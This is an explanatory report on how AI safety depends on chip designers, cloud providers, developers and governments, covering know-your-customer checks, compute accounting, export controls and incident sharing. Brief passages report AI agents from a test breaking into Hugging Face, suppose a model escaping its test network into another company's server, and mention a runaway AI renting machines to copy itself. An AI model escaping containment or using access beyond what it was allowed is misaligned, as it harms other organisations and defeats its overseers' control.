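# How AI safety coordination depends on cloud providers, governments and the wider AI supply chain

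## The companies and public bodies involved, and what each controls

AI safety coordination is the work that AI companies, their suppliers, their customers and governments do together to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes checking who rents large numbers of chips, testing models before release, warning other companies about attacks and stopping a system that has gone wrong. A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, cannot do all of this alone because it makes few of the things it depends on. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025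 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

### Chips

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train a model or to run it afterwards. Engineers measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. In 2023 the US government required developers to report training runs above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which no publicly known model had reached by early 2024.

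Compute is easier to oversee than the other ingredients of AI because it comes from physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: inspectors can find and count chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them to a particular buyer, anyone can measure their speed, and few companies make them. Training data, algorithms and finished models are harder to oversee because anyone who has a copy can pass on another.

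Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make its chips. A designer knows from its orders who bought which chips and how many, but not what the buyers compute with them. The designer can refuse a sale, and a government can forbid one, as the United States did in October 2022 when it banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. It is less clear whether a designer can also control who its customers lease the chips to. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relayed a claim that Nvidia had told cloud providers to lease its chips only to customers Nvidia approved. Nvidia denied that it had paused the initiative.

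### Data centres and cloud providers

Cloud providers install chips in data centres and rent out their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its count does not include every owner. Meta keeps most of its share for its own use.

Cloud providers learn a good deal about their customers by billing them and keeping the machines running. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and published privacy policies to work out what information providers collect and how easily a customer could disguise it.

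| Kind of information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details: name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records: type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Readings for a group of linked machines: power use, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
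| Readings for one machine: how busy its chips and memory are | Some providers do | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content of the job: code, data, settings | Normally not | The provider cannot normally inspect it |

Billing records are especially useful because the provider can use them to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours rented. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the American threshold of 2023. But the chips might run at 40 per cent of top speed, in which case the true figure is about 6.2 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The provider also cannot tell from the bill whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones or spent the whole period answering users' questions.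 Power and traffic readings help distinguish these uses. The provider would have to look inside the job to find out what a model is for or what data went into it.

Cloud providers routinely suspend entire accounts. They cannot pick out one dangerous model among a customer's jobs, for the same reason that they cannot read those jobs. Because a suspension affects everything on the account, mistakes can be very disruptive. In 2026 the hosting company Railway blamed Google Cloud for wrongly suspending its account and causing a major outage (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*).

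Because of these records and this power, regulators are interested in cloud providers as intermediaries, private companies through which a regulator can learn about or act on other companies. Airlines already play a similar role when they verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding, as do banks when they look for illicit money. The basic tool is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which requires a company to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before serving them.

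### Developers, hosting sites, testers and business customers

The developer knows most about the model, including how the training went and what the safety tests found. When customers use the model through the developer's own servers, it can also monitor what they ask. The developer can delay a release, block a request or close an account.

Most of that control disappears with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies. The largest models are somewhat protected by their size because they need data-centre hardware, and someone who stole one would need the resources of a large corporation or a state to run it. But as Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) pointed out, open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen keep improving and often need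 much less hardware than their closed rivals.

People usually get open-weight models from a hosting site, of which Hugging Face is the best known. The site records who uploaded a model and how often others downloaded it. It can take the file down, but it cannot remove copies people have already downloaded. Hosting sites can also be attacked. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. Software suppliers similarly have little control over copies already in use. Developers build on code libraries that other companies and volunteers maintain, and a maintainer who finds a flaw can publish a fix but rarely knows everyone who needs it.

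Outside testers, such as the non-profit METR or a government institute, probe a model for dangerous abilities. Auditors check whether a company follows the rules it has written or signed. Both see roughly what the developer allows, unless a law gives them more access, and neither can normally stop a release. They produce evidence for developers, customers and regulators to act on.

Business customers monitor the model in use, sometimes inside their own computer systems, where the developer may be unable to see it. They can switch it off in those systems but have much less power to keep it running, as many of them found in June 2026.

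### Governments

Governments can legally require companies to do things that others in the supply chain can only request. Before 2023, according to Sastry and colleagues, the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the public did. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

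A government can also stop a model outright. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, issued a directive that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models (The Irish Times, *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners*, 2026). The order reportedly covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 12 June Anthropic disabled the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all its customers, including Americans. It had probably never checked its users' nationality, so it could not quickly block only the foreigners.

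The United States could do this because Anthropic is an American company. European businesses had no comparable control over the service they were paying for, and Solicitors Journal advised lawyers to review the suspension and export-control clauses in their contracts. It also expected the EU to treat the episode as support for its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to keep Europe's access to important AI from depending on foreign governments' decisions.

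### A refused customer

In a hypothetical case, a small firm asks a developer's model for help breaking into hospital computers, and the developer closes the firm's account. The firm then downloads an open-weight model and asks a cloud provider for chips to retrain it. The provider runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, discovers that the owners gave false addresses and refuses the order. A second provider, which checks only that the payment card works, later accepts the same order.

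The developer knows what the firm wanted to do, and the first provider knows that the firm lied about its owners. Only the second provider can still stop the firm, but nobody has told that provider any of this. It also has little reason to ask, because it made the sale only after its competitor refused.

Stricter checks at the second provider would help, but the firm could then spread its work over several providers and look small to each of them. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to report in a standard form so that someone could add up a customer's use across all of them. They compared the tactic to criminals breaking a large bank transaction into small ones to escape automatic reporting. With the technology of 2024, training a very large model required chips in the same place, so splitting work this way suited many modest jobs better than a single run at the frontier.

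### Firms with several roles

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out compute and develop AI models. Google also designs chips, and Epoch AI estimates that these made it the largest holder of AI compute at the end of 2025. All three companies also invest in developers that rent from them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, cited public reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The agreements required the developers to spend a large part of this money on their investor's cloud services.

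A cloud provider that invests in an AI developer can learn far more about it than one that only rents it computing power. The FTC staff found that the partnerships could give a cloud provider confidential information about a developer's models, methods, finances and customers, which it might use to build competing products. Some agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and the evidence the companies supplied went no later than September 2024.

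Closer access could help with safety, because an engineer working alongside the developer may notice problems that billing records would not show. But the provider also has incentives not to suspend a developer. If it holds shares in the developer, it loses revenue and lowers the value of its own investment. If it only competes with the developer, the suspension looks like an attack on a rival, even if the safety reason is good. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, there is no separate provider to check the records.

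Developers have begun to sell compute themselves. SpaceX, which acquired the developer xAI in 2026, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI noted. A developer's compute supplier may now also be its customer and its competitor. According to Synergy Research Group figures published in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), SpaceX took 3 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic 2 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google. Those shares cover all cloud services, and AI accounts for about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

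### Sharing, reporting and responding

In the case of the refused customer, the warning existed but never reached the company that needed it. People trying to fix this problem use three easily confused terms. Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of threats, flaws and findings among companies and other bodies. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a defined kind of event has happened. Incident response is containing an incident and repairing its effects while it unfolds.

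Suppose a model under test escapes its closed network and gets into another company's server. Engineers cut the connection and help the other company replace its passwords, which is incident response. The developer's lawyers notify a regulator before the legal deadline, which is incident reporting. Later, the developer tells its rivals how the model escaped so that they can close the same gap, which is information sharing.

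If a firewall had held at the last moment, the event would have been a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but did not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which frontier developers share safety information, addresses such cases in a 2026 brief. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* favors voluntary reporting of near misses, arguing that too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from companies that would have to file the reports and would benefit from a narrow reporting requirement.

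### Turning points, 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden issues Executive Order 14110.
- **January 2024:** The US Department of Commerce proposes identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **March 2025:** Members of the Frontier Model Forum sign an agreement to share information on frontier AI risks.
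- **12 June 2026:** Anthropic disables Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI discloses several weeks of safety cooperation with Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.
- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments described by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.
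- **3 December 2026:** US officials and the signatories set dates for outside auditors, internal controls and board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

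## 2023 and 2024: the proposal that cloud providers help to enforce AI rules

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations, but a Chinese company could still legally rent time on the same chips from a cloud provider. American providers had no general duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed closing this gap by having cloud providers carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, had called for something similar a few months earlier.

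A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such renting. Egan and Heim opposed a ban because American providers would lose business and Chinese customers would turn to data centres beyond American control. They also thought renting gave the government more precise control than selling chips. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, whereas a provider knows how much a customer is using and can cut off access at any time.

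Egan and Heim were also concerned about domestic safety. Training compute had grown by a factor of about 55 million since 2010, and training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had cost an estimated $50 million. Very few customers buy compute on that scale, so a provider can investigate each of them thoroughly, which it could never do for everyone who rents a server. A government that knows who these customers are also knows which companies to question about risks. Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4.

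The threshold would have to change over time. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The government could raise it if society gets better at coping with misuse.

### Checking the customer

The list of details a provider would collect comes largely from banking. The customer would supply its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors. The customer would also identify its beneficial owners, the people who really control the company or hold at least a quarter of it, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers. The provider would check these details against government registers and ask in general terms what the compute was for. If the customer planned to rent some of the compute to others, the provider would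 look into them too.

The provider would keep most of this information in its own files. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile, such as by appearing on a sanctions list, failing to explain where its money came from or wanting far more compute than developers normally use for a leading model. An identity check would also make it harder for a runaway AI program to rent machines for copies of itself, since the program would have to pass as a legitimate company.

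Collecting these documents is fairly easy because companies already give most of them to their banks, but catching a determined liar is harder. Heim and colleagues suggested using the more expensive checks that banks run on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. They also warned that AI tools were making it easier to produce convincing fake identity documents.

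From 1972, American banks had to report large cash transactions, but regulators did little to enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers then tried harder to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim concluded from this that the government would need to fine cloud providers that deliberately ignored the rules, and might pay employees who exposed them.

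### Four jobs for a cloud provider

In March 2024 Heim and colleagues extended the idea from checking identities to helping enforce AI rules in general. They proposed four roles for cloud providers.

| Role | What the provider needs | What it can do without reading customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards, firewalls, updated firmware, separation between customers | Keep out most opportunistic thieves, but probably not a state's hackers |
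| Record keeper | Identity documents, bills and usage logs, most of which it already keeps | Help establish after an incident who rented which machines and when |
| Verifier | Identity checks, chip-hour counts, readings of power, network traffic and chip activity | Estimate how much computation a customer did and, probably, whether it was large-scale training |
| Enforcer | Control over accounts and machines | Refuse, slow down or cut off a customer |

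The cloud provider and the developer share the work of security. The provider can protect the building and the network, but the developer decides which of its employees may open the files that contain a model. The provider's protections do not help much if a thief has one of those employees' passwords.

A provider acting as a record keeper stores information and hands it over when the law requires, but acting as a verifier takes more effort. Suppose a developer says it will train several small models, none of which requires notifying the government. The provider would compare that statement with the developer's actual use and ask for an explanation if the two did not match. It could then refer the case to a regulator, who might know things about the customer that the provider did not.

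To enforce the rules without closing a customer's account, a provider could withhold a large block of chips until the customer proved that it had notified the government, or reduce the customer's capacity during an investigation. In 2024, however, the US government had no explicit power to make a provider stop a customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later. Heim and colleagues wanted new legislation, with a right of appeal.

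Heim and colleagues suggested using confidential computing to verify what happens inside a job, such as whether the developer ran a particular safety test. With this technique, a protected area of the chip runs the job, hidden from the provider. The chip can then produce a signed statement about the job, so a customer could prove, without revealing the model, that it had run a test. The hardware existed in 2024, but nobody had fully validated this use of it in commercial data centres.

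### Counting a customer's compute

Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, one chip rented for one hour. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula for turning these bills into an estimate of total computation, drawing on the method that Heim and colleagues called compute accounting:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

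Peak speed comes from the chip's specifications. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

For a worked example, assume that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that utilisation is 40 per cent and that the chips run without a break for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. One chip then performs

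10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the American reporting threshold of 2023, would need about 96,000 of these chips.

Egan and Heim wanted providers to set warnings at points such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. In the example, these would come on days 15 and 24. The provider would complete its checks before the customer reached the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without passing them. Egan and Heim expected most cases to be simpler, because customers ordering tens of thousands of chips negotiate with the sales department first.

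The result depends heavily on utilisation. At 30 per cent the same run would need about 129,000 chips, and at 50 per cent about 77,000. Providers can estimate utilisation more accurately, rather than assume a figure, by reading the chips' built-in counts of executed instructions or by measuring traffic to and from the chips' memory. Power consumption also helps, though it does not rise in strict proportion to the work done.

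Even an exact total of a customer's computing use covers more than the training of a single model, because developers run many experiments before and during the main training run. Egan and Heim estimate that total use is perhaps two to four times what the final run takes, so a customer who uses 10²⁶ FLOP may have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is therefore mainly useful for deciding which customers to question.

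### One training run at four providers

The customer in the example could instead rent 24,000 chips from each of four providers. Each provider would count about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold, which is too little to trigger a warning. Splitting the work among three providers would also keep each count below the 50 per cent warning level.

Splitting the training across four data centres is awkward because they would have to exchange data throughout. A customer might prefer to train at one provider for a week and then move the half-finished model to the next. To address this, Heim and colleagues proposed that providers monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If providers set a second threshold at that rate, whether a customer crosses it depends on how the customer splits the work.

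| Arrangement | Total at each provider | Alarm on the total? | Alarm on the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, 96,000 chips for 30 days | 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Four providers in turn, 96,000 chips for 7.5 days each | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes |
| Four providers at once, 24,000 chips each for 30 days | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No |

They also argued that a well-placed threshold makes splitting a run across providers impractical. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one. If the threshold sits just above today's models, the next generation will take about ten times the threshold, and its developer would have to split the run across more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. On the assumptions above, each provider would have to supply nearly 96,000 chips. The argument is good for the very largest runs, but it does not apply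 to a model that only just reaches the threshold. It also weakens if better algorithms allow smaller runs to produce dangerous abilities while the threshold stays the same.

Someone has to add up the totals from all four providers to catch a customer who uses four at once. Avellar and Grunewald reached this conclusion in August 2026, when they first published their proposal for "compute provisioning audits" to support export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces those controls, might let a foreign cloud provider buy American chips on condition that it limited how much computing power it sold to customers outside the United States. Twice a year the provider would calculate each customer's FLOP, check the result against its bills and submit it to BIS or an approved auditor. Because a customer could spread its work across providers, Avellar and Grunewald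 thought the audits would probably need a platform on which providers share information, like the one American banks use to detect fraud.

The researchers classed the audits as novel, meaning that nobody yet used them to enforce export controls, and rated their effectiveness as medium because a sophisticated customer could find ways round them. They based both ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests. The audits might prove a violation but would often come too late to prevent it, because a 30-day training run could be over months before the next report.

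Sharing customer information also creates a legal problem, because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance. They cited a 2014 precedent, in which the competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two providers could use it to find a shared customer, but it would fail if the customer signed up under a different company name at each, unless both providers had identified the same owner behind the two names.

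### Telling training from other work

A provider can learn more from a compute total if it also knows what kind of job the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues call identifying the kind of job workload classification. In 2024 they expected a frontier training run to be distinguishable from a model answering users' questions, because the training run would keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data with each other in regular ways and sending little to the outside internet.

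The provider would first list which of its hardware could handle a frontier training run. It would record how known jobs behave on those machines and use the records to set rules or train a classifier. Customers would declare what they planned to do, the classifier would check the declaration, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases.

The early results were encouraging, but researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, with less varied software and hardware than a commercial data centre has. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers were 95 per cent accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs, though a regulator would need to make a somewhat different distinction. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high. If a provider examined 10,000 jobs, including 20 frontier training runs, and the classifier was wrong about 5 per cent of the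 frontier runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs, it would find 19 of the 20 runs and raise about 500 false alarms.

A dishonest customer could also disguise the job, for example by using a less efficient training method that produces a different pattern of activity. Heim and colleagues thought the expense would deter many customers, since even a small loss of efficiency adds a lot to a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, but a state or a criminal group might pay it. Heim and colleagues did not test a classifier against a customer who was trying to fool it, and left that problem to future research. No one has yet shown that classifiers can withstand deliberate evasion, so it is safer to treat their results as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a violation. Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 audits avoid the problem by counting all of a customer's compute, whatever the job.

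### Privacy, foreign providers and private data centres

Cloud customers expect privacy, and they would fiercely oppose any scheme that let providers read their code. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 address this concern by relying on chip-hours and power readings, which describe the machines and not the data. Heim and colleagues added that the rules would affect only a few large companies, whereas European data protection law mainly protects individuals. Providers could also limit their reports to the government to cases where they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

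This addresses the worry about reading data better than the one about governments. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. Confidential computing would limit what a provider could hand over, but the government would still learn who was buying compute and how much, which is sensitive information about a foreign competitor.

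Customers who dislike the checks could also go abroad. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough power for a large training run, though only a minority of them held AI chips. American companies owned most of the data centres, so rules in the United States alone would have broad reach, but over time strict rules in one country could drive business to others. Egan and Heim proposed modelling a solution on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and names countries that fall short. Heim and colleagues considered a tougher version, in which countries would get advanced chips only if they adopted the oversight rules.

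That threat works only while the United States and its allies lead in chipmaking, and it could damage the American chip industry. Some governments may also prefer to attract business with lighter rules. Avellar and Grunewald's condition on chip sales is easier to introduce because it binds individual companies and needs no treaty. They thought similar checks could later help to verify an international agreement. Because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, their proposal would rely heavily on private auditors to do the checking, but there is no system yet for approving those auditors.

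Some developers, such as Google, train models in their own data centres, where no separate provider can check the records. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to treat internal use like any other. They suggested government inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a register of chip sales, which would let inspectors compare the chips a company had bought with those it had declared. Executive Order 14110 covered part of this by requiring owners to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 of the chips in the example. These measures are reasonable, but they amount to ordinary government inspection rather than checks by a cloud provider.

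### Open-weight models and inference

A customer who downloads an open-weight model skips the most expensive part of building one. Adapting the model can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so the work would fall below a threshold set for frontier training. Egan and Heim accepted this limit because they thought a threshold low enough to cover every risky model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. The scheme can still alert the government that someone is training a very large model before the developer publishes it.

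The greatest difficulty comes from inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Egan and Heim left it out of their proposal, and Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the American and European compute thresholds also left it out. This mattered less when a model's abilities depended mainly on its training. Developers can now improve results by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari suggests, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements, that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model can use more compute when it runs.

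There is some evidence for this effect. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite results in which DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. They warn that people with bad intentions may turn to open models as this performance gap narrows. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind. They still consider rules about models necessary, and see oversight of cloud providers as one of several additions to those rules.

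Compute accounting works poorly for inference because dangerous use can require little compute. Under the worked example's assumptions, a customer who rents 1,000 chips to run a model performs about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day and would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the amount of compute still indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. That could reveal a very large deployment, but a customer with 1,000 chips would hardly stand out at a big provider.

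Identity checks are also harder to apply to inference than to training. A training run involves one large customer with a long contract, whereas a popular model receives enormous numbers of short requests, many of them from other programs. If a developer serves the model from rented machines, the cloud provider's customer is the developer, and only the developer deals with the people sending requests. Finding dangerous requests would usually require reading them, so the main reply to the privacy objection, that nobody needs to read customer data, does not apply to inference.

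Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that fifteen already had some commercial technology behind them. This finding applies when whoever runs the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards inside it, though controls on the platform where it runs may still work. If a cloud provider had some reason to investigate, it could still close that person's account.

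## 2021 to 2026: attempts to require customer checks by law

The US government began working on identity checks for cloud customers more than two years before Egan and Heim published their proposal, and its concern was hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking targets from them and moving to new servers before investigators could obtain records. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the department to also propose requiring providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

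The Commerce Department combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. Cloud providers would have to comply only if the department finalized the rule, and there is no public sign that it has finalized or formally withdrawn it. Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. American cloud providers therefore still have no general duty to verify their foreign customers' identities. The duties that apply as of December 2026 come from export controls and mainly concern chips outside the United States and customers with ties to China.

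| Measure | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | Commerce must propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Places no duty on providers without a final rule |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Commerce must propose reports on foreign customers' large training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | Providers verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Never took effect |
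| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licences for advanced chips and some model weights | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Licence conditions for some chip sales to China, January 2026 | Buyers screen the people who use the chips remotely | Binding on licence holders |
| Interim rule on remote access, November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent substantial compute to Chinese and certain other companies | Binding since 19 November |
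| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce may regulate remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House, not the Senate |
| Chip Security Act | Chipmakers track where their chips are | Still a bill |

### The proposed rule of January 2024

BIS's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have applied to every American company that rents out processing, storage or networks, including resellers and companies offering free trials. It would have required them to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP address. They would have used this information to work out which customers were foreign, then verified those customers' identities.

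The checks extended to the customer's beneficial owners, including anyone with a stake of at least 25 per cent. If a German investor owned 30 per cent of an American start-up, the provider would still have to verify the investor's identity. Providers could choose their own methods, as long as these gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would have to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and tell the Commerce Department each year how often they had failed to verify someone. They would also have 30 days to stop dealing with any foreign reseller that did not run similar checks.

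Under the proposal, a provider would have to report a training run if it knew, or should have known, that a foreign customer was training a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. These included models that could find software flaws, write deceptive messages or choose targets. The proposal set no compute threshold. The department planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed. Each report would identify the customer and describe the training run, including its estimated computation, its start and completion dates, and the customer's training and cybersecurity practices.

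The Secretary of Commerce would also gain the power to restrict or prohibit accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a country that many hackers used. Companies that broke the rules, for example by failing to set up an identity programme or report a training run, could face civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. Criminal penalties, which can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison, would apply mainly to deliberate violations.

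Order 14110 only instructed the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud providers, and Trump revoked the order before any provider had to file a report under them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) therefore gives the order too much credit when it argues that the order showed such reporting is workable.

### Cost, privacy and lost customers

In September 2021, the Commerce Department asked for views on identity checks and received 21 responses. Most respondents who discussed current practice expected the checks to be a burden. The industry had no standard set of customer details to collect, and providers normally asked for little more than an email address and a payment method. Some respondents doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers would know how to get round them.

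The department responded by letting each provider design checks to suit its size and risks. It dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers and offered exemptions to providers with good security practices for preventing abuse. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher number would apply only if every American telecommunications reseller also resold cloud services, which the department thought unlikely.

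The cost objection is stronger against the department's proposal than against Egan and Heim's, which applied only to the largest customers. The department's rule would have covered a foreign student renting one small server. Covering small customers makes sense for catching hackers, who need little computing power, but most of the checking would have had nothing to do with advanced AI.

Some respondents were concerned about European and Californian privacy law. The department replied that these laws either did not protect the information it wanted or contained exemptions that would apply. Its answer to the concern that foreign customers would move to foreign providers was weaker. It said it had tried to keep costs down, but a provider abroad could still have offered the same service without the checks.

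### How the proposal compares with banking

American banks verify the identity of every new customer, including Americans, and collect an identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number. They keep the identifying information for five years after an account closes. They must also report suspicious transactions to the government, whereas the Commerce Department only asked for views on whether cloud providers should report warning signs.

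Banks have a strong financial reason to take customer checks seriously. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its American anti-money-laundering programme and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The case also shows that a large bank with a compliance department and decades-old legal duties can still fail to stop criminals from using its accounts. Cloud providers would have started with less experience under the 2024 proposal, but it never took effect, so none has paid a penalty under it.

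A bank can also look at the size, source and destination of a payment, and those details are often what makes it suspicious. A cloud provider that has verified a customer's passport knows much less about the job the customer is running. Identity checks are therefore more useful for excluding known offenders and tracing people after an attack than for discovering that a legitimate company is training a dangerous model.

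### Renting a chip without exporting it

Export law developed around things that cross borders, such as machines, software and technical documents. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Indonesia, the chip stays in Indonesia and only data crosses the border. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Cloud companies had organised their compliance work around this view for nearly twenty years (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026).

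In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls to sales anywhere in the world if the chips were for an entity based in China. It did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet Chinese demand for rented chips. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips in Indonesia, in a deal worth about $100 million. The chips' buyer ordered them only after the Indonesian operator had found its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which relayed an investigation by The Wall Street Journal.

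BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement also covers chips sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained. Data centres that had already received such chips without a licence could keep using them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). The guidance dealt with who receives chips, so it did not settle whether a Chinese company could rent chips owned by someone else.

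The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by letting BIS require licences and impose penalties for remote use of controlled items, as it already can for exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In early December the Senate had still not passed it, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

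### The remote-access rule of November 2026

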